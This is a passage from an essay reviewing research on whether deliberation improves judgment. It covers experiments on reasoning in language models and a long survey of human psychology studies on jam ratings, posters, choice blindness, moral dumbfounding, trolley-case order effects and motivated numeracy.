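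Other experiments switched thinking on and off, which is a cruder comparison but avoids the problem that models choose how long to reason. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) planted distracting instructions in the text given to Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Thinking made the small and medium models of the standard design worse at ignoring these instructions, but it helped all three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

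*SyntaxBench* (2026) tested more recent models on simple letter operations. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with thinking on a palindrome test, while Gemma4-31B did almost equally well with or without it on tasks where it was already nearly perfect. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means, but it led models away from a correct first answer on some trick questions. Longer reasoning can evidently still hurt newer models, but the harm varies so much between models and tasks that results for Claude Opus 4 or R1 are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

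### What carries over to judgments of quality

The errors in predicting grades are the closest to those a judge might make about a story. Both tasks involve combining several features into one verdict, and longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to find a plausible reason to count a feature that hardly matters. But the researchers could recognise this shift as a mistake only because every student had an actual grade. If an AI judge gives more weight to symbolism and less to surprise after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, nobody can tell whether its judgment has improved or worsened without a reference standard.

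The remedy that worked for grades, giving the judge worked examples, might also work for stories. The examples would be similar stories with readers' verdicts, and the judge could compare the new story with them. Its judgments would then reflect those readers' taste, so the choice of readers would matter a lot.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how far models trust a source, a judgment that leaves more room for opinion. It varied how sources presented their methods and figures, and measured each source's influence on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. The models were overtrusting with thinking off, and turning it on did not correct this. In both conditions, sources with specious figures had almost the same influence as sources with plausible methods. With thinking on, the advantage of a plausible presentation over a minimal one was slightly larger for Sonnet (0.53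 against 0.48 on the paper's index) and Opus (0.50 against 0.48), about twice as large for Qwen (0.24 against 0.11), and slightly smaller for Haiku.

Models can also use their thinking to justify an answer instead of deducing one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions about what other people believe or intend, and found that they often worked backwards from the options to justify one of them. Making the models reason to an answer before matching it to the options countered this. This is harder to do with an AI judge comparing two stories, because the judge can't work out which is better before seeing both. Separately, ambiguity led the models to search in many directions and correct themselves for the worse, and limiting the length of their thinking helped.

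## People who analyse their own tastes in jam, posters and courses

Most people can tell whether they like a jam more easily than they can explain why. If taste works like memory for faces, putting it into words could make it less reliable. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this on strawberry jam more than thirty years before researchers ran similar tests on language models.

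### Jams and courses

In the first of two studies, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five jams with those of trained experts. The experts' ratings ranged from good to bad. After tasting the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their university major, which kept them equally busy without making them think about jam. Then all the students rated the jams.

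The ratings of students who had written about their majors correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.55. For students who had analysed their reasons, the correlation was 0.11, which is almost no relationship. Both figures appear in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader essay by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who criticise much of what others have concluded from the experiment.

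Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with only 49 students. If students' preferences were unrelated to the experts', each student's correlation across five jams would vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average for a group of 24 would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The average of 0.11 is therefore about what random rankings would produce, while the gap of 0.44 between the groups is roughly three times its standard error. The number of jams is a bigger worry than the number of students, because everyone tasted the same five, and another five might have had qualities that are easier to describe.

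In the second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. According to Wilson and Schooler, analysing reasons drew students' attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute made their judgments more moderate, so that good and bad courses looked more alike.

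In the weighting model, analysing reasons adds bias. Rating every attribute, an obvious remedy for a biased handful of reasons, caused a different problem here by leaving more of the decision to noise. Suppose a student scores the better of two courses 1.5 points higher on average, and the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 2 points. The student picks the better course about 77% of the time. If rating a long list of attributes shrinks the average lead to 0.5 points, that falls to about 60%, even though the student still tends to favour the better course.

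### Posters and later regret

The earlier studies judged people's jam preferences by whether they agreed with experts, but it is hard to see how a student is harmed by preferring a different brand. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*. They asked instead whether people who analysed their reasons would still be happy with their choice a few weeks later.

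Forty-three women at the University of Virginia each saw five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. After rating the posters, each woman learned that she could take one home, and chose it while the experimenter was out of the room.

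Twenty of the 21 women who had not analysed their reasons took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. The other eight women who had analysed their reasons took a humorous poster. An average of 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the 43 women by telephone. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters, by about half a standard deviation.

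These women's original ratings of the posters they took home were, if anything, slightly higher than the other group's. The researchers therefore think the women's old preferences came back after they took the posters home.

Women who analysed their reasons and still took a painting scored −0.10 on the satisfaction index, while women who took a painting without analysing their reasons scored 0.23. This fits less well with the explanation that regret comes from abandoning a first preference, which predicts that the two groups would be equally happy. Some of the women who analysed their reasons may have switched from one painting to the other, which this comparison would not show. The researchers reached only six of the eight who took humorous posters. These six were the least satisfied group, as the explanation predicts, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

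### How reasons change the weights

Wilson and colleagues explain the change with the example of a woman who looks at a Monet and likes it, without knowing exactly why. When she tries to explain her reaction, she thinks of reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, such as that some of the colours are unpleasant or that a haystack is a boring subject. She takes these reasons as evidence of her attitude and concludes that she doesn't like the painting much. She now gives more weight to colour and subject, and less to whatever produced her first reaction. Over the following weeks she stops thinking about the reasons and goes back to her usual way of looking at pictures.

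This could reverse a choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Monet scores 4 points higher than the cat on atmosphere, which is hard to describe, and the cat scores 3 points higher on having a clear joke, which is easy to describe. With weights of 0.7 for atmosphere and 0.3 for the joke, the Monet wins by 2.8 − 0.9 = 1.9 points. If writing down reasons swaps the weights, the cat wins by 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9 points, even though the woman has seen nothing new in either poster. When the weights swap back three weeks later, she prefers the Monet to the cat she chose.

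The women's written reasons support the first step. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for the paintings. Their reasons were therefore more favourable to the humorous posters, although women who wrote no reasons strongly preferred the paintings. The second step also has support. An assistant scored how much liking each woman's reasons implied, and these scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the women's later ratings.

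This is different from rationalization, in which the verdict comes first and the reasons have no effect on it. Wilson and colleagues accept that people often invent reasons for what they already want. But their experiment randomly assigned who wrote reasons, so writing them must have caused the difference in choices. People can give an honest account of their reasons and still judge worse. The women in this experiment did well on the fourth test of correction, which compares stated reasons with what moves the verdict, but failed the first because their verdicts moved away from the standard.

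Newell and Shanks suggest that students who expect someone to check their consistency may adjust their ratings to fit the reasons they wrote. This is another possible explanation for the close match between reasons and ratings, which also appeared in the jam study. In the poster experiment, the instructions said that nobody would collect the reasons, the experimenter dropped them in a waste bin in front of each woman, and the women posted their ratings anonymously through a slot. These precautions can't remove a private wish to be consistent, but if that wish changed the ratings, the reasons would still have influenced the verdict.

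### Were the judgments worse, or only different?

For the courses, the expert opinion was other students' evaluations. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (2016) reviewed research on what these evaluations measure. Highly rated teachers contributed most to learning as tested at the end of the course, but teachers with relatively low ratings seemed to have been more effective when researchers looked at how students did in later, related courses. A student who ignored the ratings after thinking hard may therefore have chosen a course that taught them less that term but prepared them better for later ones.

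The experts are a better standard for jam, since they had training and practice in tasting. Even so, The MIT Press Reader essay points out that very few studies show people making objectively worse choices after giving reasons, rather than choices that agree less with someone else's.

Predictions of basketball games can be checked against the results, so a difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss as a difference of taste. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) asked self-described basketball experts to predict the eight games in one round of the American college championship, in 1995 and again in 1996. Those who first analysed their reasons did worse, though eight games a year is a small set of outcomes. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) cites this result among the harms of deliberation. The reweighting account would explain it if details about particular players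 are easier to write down than a team's overall record but predict results less well.

Newell and Shanks also question when students in the jam study wrote their reasons. Most tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they were explaining flavours from memory. In an early version of the study, five students wrote their reasons immediately after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed more closely with the experts'. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but fading memory, rather than analysis, may have caused some of the disagreement with the experts.

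The same essay describes an experiment by the psychologist Nalini Ambady that helps to separate the two. People watched short clips of college teachers and rated how effective each one was. One group rated them immediately, a second counted backwards in nines from 1,000 while watching, a third spent a minute listing reasons after each clip, and a fourth waited for a minute. The group that listed reasons was much less accurate than the other three, which did about equally well. Waiting did no harm, so delay alone can't explain the effect. Ambady's earlier work on such clips again measured accuracy against students' evaluations of their teachers, which limits what "accurate" means here.

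JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, repeated the jam study. The average correlation with the standard was near 0.60 when people gave no reasons and below 0.20 when they did, very close to the original figures. This is weaker evidence than a large replication with a plan published in advance, because a publisher has little reason to film a teaching demonstration that fails.

### Less consistent preferences

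Nordgren and Dijksterhuis asked whether deliberation also makes people less consistent, which is relevant to the second test of correction. In five experiments, people rated a set of things, did something else for 40 or 50 minutes, and rated the same things again among some new ones. They marked their ratings on a line without numbers, which made their first answers hard to remember.

In the first experiment, 32 students rated the attractiveness of Chinese characters. Some were told to think hard and find clear reasons, and others were told to follow their first impression. On a 50-point scale, the ratings of students told to think hard changed by an average of 7.9 points between sessions, compared with 5.8 for the others.

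The second experiment used four paintings from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and four from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, so the researchers could check accuracy as well. The 73 students rated the Museum of Modern Art's paintings higher overall, by 1.6 points among those who deliberated and 3.3 points among those who went by first impressions. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly for either set of paintings, so the safest reading is that deliberation didn't make the students better judges of paintings.

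Telling people to follow their first impression might have made them unusually consistent, so the third experiment added a group with no instructions about how to think. All 60 participants tasted jellybeans. Ratings changed by 4.7 points among deliberators, 3.2 among those who followed first impressions and 3.4 among those with no instructions. So deliberation seems to have made people less consistent than they normally are.

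The last two experiments varied the number of features to weigh. The deliberators were less consistent when apartments had nine attributes (6.6 points against 5.2), but there was no significant difference when apartments had three. In the final experiment, everyone deliberated about Chinese characters. People who considered only symmetry changed their ratings by 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 for people who considered five features. An earlier study of faces, by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone, suggests a likely reason. People who explained their ratings weighted features less consistently from one face to the next, so a hooked nose might count in favour of one face and against another.

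If this is right, analysing reasons adds noise as well as bias. But the evidence is weaker than five successful experiments would suggest. If the instructions had made no difference, the main result in each experiment would still have had roughly a 3% to 5% chance of occurring. Five tests of a real effect usually produce at least one or two much clearer results, and a run of narrow successes can mean that unsuccessful analyses went unpublished. The deliberation was also very short. In the first session with Chinese characters, the deliberators spent 4.6 seconds on each character and the others spent 2.4. The results are therefore weak evidence about someone who thinks for an hour.

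Wilson and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own work, since their participants also thought only briefly. They mention a separate experiment in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions showed about as much attitude change as people who did so once. Repetition apparently neither worsened nor repaired the harm.

### Who is less affected

The reweighting account predicts that analysing reasons won't change some people's opinions. If everything a person knows about a painting supports the same opinion, it doesn't matter which reasons come to mind first. Wilson and others had earlier found this pattern in politics, where analysing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little but not those of people who knew a lot.

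In the poster experiment, the researchers divided 35 of the women by how many art courses they had taken. The table gives their average ratings on a nine-point scale.

| Type of poster | Fewer art courses, no analysis | Fewer art courses, after analysis | More art courses, no analysis | More art courses, after analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Humorous | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |

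Analysis eliminated a preference of almost four points for the paintings among women with less training, but made little difference among those with more. It also lowered later satisfaction more in the first group (from 0.21 to −0.54) than in the second (from 0.14 to −0.02). With so few women in each cell, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either measure, and training had no detectable effect on which poster they took.

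The effect of analysing reasons also depends on the object. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people can explain why they like a can opener without being misled, because there are few plausible reasons and those are probably the real ones. Even wrong reasons do no harm if they support the first reaction. Someone who loves a painting for its atmosphere but credits its colours will still love it. Paying attention to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt attitudes in the same way.

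*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) describes an experiment by Mamede and colleagues, who gave doctors a structured procedure for thinking through difficult diagnoses. Experienced doctors were 50% more accurate when they used the procedure than when they answered immediately, while novices did worse with it. This suggests that the benefit of deliberation depends on what a person already knows, because the procedure can only bring out existing knowledge. It doesn't show that experts can reason their way to better taste, since a diagnosis is a question of fact.

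Participants in the basketball study considered themselves experts, but analysing their reasons still made their predictions worse, which suggests that expertise alone is not a reliable safeguard. People who follow a sport closely may know many facts that are easy to mention but have little to do with who wins.

### Does unconscious thought choose better?

If explaining a preference can distort it, perhaps people should stop deliberating and let the answer come to them. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues argued for this in *Science* in 2006. They proposed that conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once, while unconscious thought can weigh many, so distracted people should make better complex decisions than people who deliberate.

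In their best-known experiment, people read 40 facts about four imaginary cars, one at a time and in random order. Some then thought about their choice for a few minutes without seeing the facts again, while others spent the time solving anagrams. The car with the most good attributes was the choice of 60% of those who solved anagrams but only 25% of those who deliberated, the same share expected from random guessing. The apartment task that Liu and colleagues gave to language models comes from the same line of research.

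According to Newell and Shanks, an experiment shows a benefit from unconscious thought only if distracted people choose better than both people who deliberate and people who answer at once. Without the second comparison, the experiment may only show that deliberating from memory is hard. Few experiments have met both requirements. Acker's 2008 meta-analysis of 17 data sets found little evidence of an advantage, and the largest effects came from the smallest samples. Newell and Rakow analysed 16 experiments from their own laboratories and found strong evidence of no difference between conscious and unconscious thought. However, in an experiment by Usher and colleagues that defined the best option separately for each participant, almost 70% of distracted people chose it, compared with fewer than 30% of those who deliberated, though the experiment had no group that answered at once.

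Payne and colleagues let one group think for as long as they liked. This group did as well as the distracted group, and both did better than people who had to think for a fixed period. People in the fixed-period group may have turned to less relevant details because they had to keep thinking after they had finished with the important ones, as some models did when experimenters made them keep reasoning.

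The standard in the car experiment is also questionable, because it gave cup holders the same weight as fuel economy. A person who cared about fuel could choose sensibly and still get the answer wrong. Newell and colleagues asked people afterwards how important each attribute was to them. Most had chosen the option their own weights favoured, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or answered immediately.

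In 2015, another Dutch group, led by Mark Nieuwenstein, ran the largest test. The MIT Press Reader recounts that almost 400 people took part, and that the researchers varied the difficulty of the distracting task, the time allowed, the complexity of the decision and the participants' goals to see whether the effect needed particular conditions. On average, about 60% chose the best option, and distraction gave no advantage under any condition. An accompanying meta-analysis found that the evidence for unconscious thought had come from relatively small studies.

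This is strong evidence against the advice to solve anagrams before buying a car. It doesn't support deliberation either, since the people who spent several minutes thinking did no better than the rest. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014), a commentary on Newell and Shanks's article, likewise finds no convincing evidence that supposedly unconscious processes produce better decisions.

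This criticism doesn't undermine the jam and poster results, which require only that a person's usual weights are reasonable and that explaining them can disturb them, not that unconscious thought is clever. Newell and Shanks accept that focusing on reasons can change a choice, but they dispute the further claim that the original preference came from a hidden process. On their account, both groups knew at the time what they were basing their choices on, but they used different things.

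### Writing a review before giving a rating

Websites run a version of this experiment when they ask for both a written review and a score. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to remember a meal out that had left them satisfied or dissatisfied. Half rated it from 1 to 5 and then wrote a review of at least 30 words, and the other half wrote the review first.

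Ratings were less extreme when people wrote the review first. In the second experiment, with 232 people, good meals averaged 4.76 and bad meals 1.69 when the rating came first, a gap of about 3.1 points. When the review came first, the averages were 4.31 and 2.01, a gap of 2.3. This narrowing resembles what happened to the students who rated every attribute of every course.

The first experiment found the same pattern in 219 people, but its published figures can't all be right. For good meals with the rating first, the paper reports an average of 4.86 and a standard deviation of 0.92. With an average that high on a scale that stops at 5, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.74. The researchers also compared millions of ratings on Yelp, where users rate first, with ratings on Letterboxd, where they review first, and found more extreme scores on Yelp. But Yelp users mostly rate local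 businesses and Letterboxd users rate films, so the order is only one of many differences between the sites.

Wang and colleagues regard the more moderate ratings as a sign of careful thought and suggest that websites could use the order to make ratings more credible. But a more moderate rating is more accurate only if the first reaction was too strong, and the experiments did not separately measure how good the meals were.

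## Moral and political verdicts and the reasons people give for them

In the poster experiment, writing down reasons changed which poster people took home, so this was not rationalization. Moral and political opinions are a more natural place to look for rationalization, but opposing sides seldom accept a common standard for scoring them. Most of the experiments therefore test whether an irrelevant change alters the verdict, or whether the stated reasons produced it.

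### Mistaken explanations of a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because people like to look at everything before they decide. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

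In another of their experiments, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read it without a description of the baby's messy crib, some without a description of the baby, and some without either. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had made the extract more moving.

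Students who had not seen the missing descriptions predicted almost exactly the effects that the readers reported. A person could therefore have guessed the readers' reports without reading the passage. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their reactions with general theories about cause and effect. On this view, an explanation is correct only when the theory happens to fit.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions were no better than their subjects' explanations. The stockings experiment also shows that position influenced the group, but not that it influenced every shopper. About one in four would have picked the pair on the right anyway, so a particular shopper who denied the influence may have been telling the truth.

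### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand people the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People spotted the switch immediately on 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting suspicions they mentioned later, they detected at most 26% of the switches.

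The researchers called this choice blindness. Independent raters found that people gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected with as much detail, emotion and confidence as for faces they had chosen. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason for the original choice. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising a smile while looking at a solemn woman. People who could look at the faces for as long as they liked noticed more switches than people who had two or five seconds.

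Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, repeated the trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half the participants saw general principles and half saw current controversies, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying two of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard. This exposed reversed versions of those statements, which participants read aloud with their original ratings still beside them.

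Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, either at once or in the interview afterwards, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Raters who didn't know the original answers then read participants' defences of their ratings, and unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals, and those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing.

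*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges the idea that people fail to notice when their choices are switched. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and on eight trials the program showed them the wrong photograph as their choice. They objected to 56% of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which trials had been switched, participants identified 84% of them, with few false alarms. Their pupils also widened more after switches than on ordinary trials, even when they said nothing.

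Ten of the 41 never objected during the experiment, but nine of those ten said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it. The results for faces, which the original experiment used, were less clear. People later identified only 29% of the switches they had not objected to, so they may really have missed many of them. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable, which also suggests that some people stay silent out of politeness.

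The true rate of blindness is therefore probably lower than the early experiments implied. But eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. If they knew about the switch, they could fluently explain a choice they knew they hadn't made. Whether or not they knew, a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the stated reasons caused the verdict.

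### Haidt's argument that moral reasons come second

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt built a general theory on findings like Nisbett and Wilson's. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that a moral judgment usually begins as an intuition, a sudden feeling that something is right or wrong, and that reasoning follows only when someone asks for a justification. He calls this the social intuitionist model and gives four reasons for it:

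1. People have a fast, automatic way of judging as well as a slow, deliberate one, and the fast one does most of the work. Impressions formed from five seconds of someone's behaviour, for example, are almost identical to impressions formed after much longer observation.
2. Reasoning usually has a side to defend. Students with strong views on the death penalty accepted research that supported them uncritically and examined opposing research much more closely.
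3. People construct justifications after the fact but experience this as objective reasoning.
4. Moral behaviour follows moral emotion more closely than it follows skill in moral reasoning. Psychopaths, who may reason well but lack the usual feelings, are the standard example.

Haidt concludes that private reasoning is rarely the direct cause of a moral judgment. He compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case, whereas earlier psychologists had compared the reasoner to a judge. In his model, arguments mainly affect other people, by triggering new intuitions in them. He allows that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict by logic, mostly when their first intuition is weak, and sometimes reach a competing intuition by imagining themselves in another person's place. He says his theory describes how people judge and does not recommend judging that way, since following intuition can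 have disastrous results.

The four reasons make the conclusion plausible but don't establish it. An intuition that comes first can still give way to later thought, and a biased search for arguments may occasionally turn up one that changes the searcher's mind. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine adds that an automatic judgment may be earlier reasoning that has become a habit. Hall and colleagues object that if people had strong moral gut feelings, a reversed opinion about prostitution or surveillance should have felt wrong to them, but many argued for it quite comfortably.

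### Moral dumbfounding and the harmless story

Haidt's evidence includes people's responses to a story about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. People who condemned this often mentioned birth defects or emotional damage. An interviewer then reminded them that the story ruled both out. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding.

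In their 2000 study, 20% of participants approved of the siblings' behaviour at first and 32% did at the end. If nobody moved the other way, about one in seven of those who had condemned it changed their minds. The other 68% of participants kept condemning it after losing the argument. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) point out in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* that the study had never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that nobody had directly replicated it.

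Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its claims were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

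The researchers then interviewed another 28 students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved of the act, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 appeared dumbfounded, because at some point they chose the statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. Yet all 21 said at the end that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers asked 17 students why they had dropped their reasons about harm, and all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have. Most of those who could explain why they did so said they had felt pressure to, or thought they had to assume that no harm had occurred. In a third study, which excluded people who had reasons about harm, the estimated rate of dumbfounding was about zero.

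This is a serious objection to the original interviews, because people can go on believing a reason after an interviewer has ruled it out. But Haidt could reply as he did to a similar inference about abortion. Opponents of abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and he notes that their disapproval could cause that belief. Similarly, people who find the siblings' behaviour revolting may become convinced that it must end badly. This reply is weakened by the fact that the 24 students who rated the story's claims had not been asked for a moral verdict first, though they could easily have formed one as they read.

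McHugh and colleagues made the same point against Royzman's way of counting in *Reasons or rationalizations*. They argued that ticking a reason on a list doesn't show that a judgment rests on it. A person should also be able to state the reason without help and should apply it to other cases. Few participants did all of this with reasons about harm, and under the stricter rule some dumbfounding reappeared. In two of the group's 2017 studies, 20% and 16% of participants admitted to having no reason for their verdict, or 32% and 24% if people who merely declared the act wrong are included. Dumbfounding therefore seems real but much less common than the famous interviews suggested. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), by the same group, found that people may give fewer reasons when a second task occupies their minds, so some failures to give reasons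 may come from a lack of mental effort.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

If practice at moral reasoning corrects moral judgments, professional philosophers should be the best evidence of it. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them with pairs of familiar dilemmas. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. Many people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the person.

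The order in which people read the two cases changed their verdicts, even though it has no bearing on whether either act is right. The effect was about as large for philosophers as for other academics and people outside universities. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means is not. Philosophers applying a settled principle should endorse it whichever case comes first. It looks more like they chose a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

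In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether people are less biased when they take longer to answer. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They also added a well-known framing problem in which the same outcome is described either as saving 200 of 600 people or as letting 400 of them die. The delay reduced neither the order effects nor the framing effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or were experts on it, did no better.

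Among people, this is the clearest failure of the second test of correction, since the advice was exactly what a philosophy teacher would give. However, the delay was short, and the participants were answering an online questionnaire. A philosopher who spends a month on an article about trolleys will probably read both cases many times and in both orders. The experiments don't show that the finished article would depend on which case the philosopher read first.

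### Motivated numeracy

Better reasoning might even make political bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2013) gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. Some saw results from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

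Patients did better without the cream: 107 of 128 non-users improved (84%), compared with 223 of 298 users (75%). The large number in the first cell wrongly suggests that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling in place of the rash. The researchers also swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed whether the correct answer favoured the ban.

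People who were good with numbers did better on the skin-cream problem. On the handgun-ban problem, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for the less numerate. The researchers propose that people stop at their first impression if they like it and work out the percentages only if they don't. On this account, people can calculate correctly and still be biased in when they choose to calculate.

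Later studies have not supported the claim that numerical skill makes the bias larger. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) failed to replicate it, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The simpler finding, that people judge evidence more favourably when it agrees with their views, is better supported, but even this doesn't necessarily show motivated reasoning. Someone who already has reason to think that gun bans reduce crime may sensibly check a table more carefully if it suggests the opposite.

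Even if the original result had held up, it would provide little evidence about the effect of thinking for longer, because numeracy is a skill people already had and the researchers did not vary how long anyone thought about the table.

### When reflection changed moral verdicts

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012) used the Julie and Mark case in a better test of whether thinking matters. Each participant got one of two arguments defending the siblings. The weak argument was that their lovemaking added to the amount of love in the world. The strong one was that people feel disgust at incest because it led to birth defects over the course of evolution, and that this is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. Some participants gave their verdict immediately, and others had to wait two minutes before giving theirs.

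The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to think. This is what one would expect if people used the time to work out whether the argument was any good. A delay that merely let the disgust fade should have helped both arguments, and the quality of the argument shouldn't have mattered so much if people had been looking only for support for their first verdict.

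In another experiment, the same researchers had some people first answer the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Those people then gave more utilitarian verdicts in moral dilemmas; that is, they were more willing to accept harm to one person to save several. This shows that reflection can change a moral verdict, but whether the new verdict was better depends on whether utilitarianism is right. The finding about arguments has a similar limit. It also rests on an interaction between two factors in one experiment, and such results often turn out weaker when others repeat the experiment.

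In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran a trial in university classrooms to test whether reasoning affects everyday behaviour. They assigned 1,332 philosophy students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

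Students might say this to please a teacher, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat, and afterwards 45% did. The charity group stayed at 52%. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers and detected no effect, but few students redeemed them.

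A 2023 follow-up by the same three researchers found a similar fall in meat purchases, from 51% to 42% of purchases above the same price. Half of its 730 students also watched a video with footage from factory farms, but the video made no difference to how many thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical. Shocking pictures therefore seem unlikely to account for the change in opinion, although they may have added to the change in purchases. The article, the discussion and the sense that a teacher took the subject seriously could each have contributed.

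These changes are modest, and most students kept eating meat. But they are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Haidt's theory, in which people's reasons only justify a verdict they have already reached. They fit better with the theory he actually proposed, because the students were considering other people's arguments.

### Reasoning alone and reasoning with others

This difference is central to the theory Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber present in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argue that reasoning evolved for argument, to help people persuade others and avoid being misled. A speaker trying to persuade has little use for objections to their own case, which would explain why people thinking alone mostly find support for what they already believe. A listener has to separate good arguments from bad ones, so people should be much more demanding of other people's arguments than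 of their own.

Their best-known evidence is Wason's selection task. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must decide which to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people solve it alone, but in one experiment about 80% of groups solved it after discussion. One member who has understood the answer can usually explain it to the rest, so a group doesn't need a majority that knows it.

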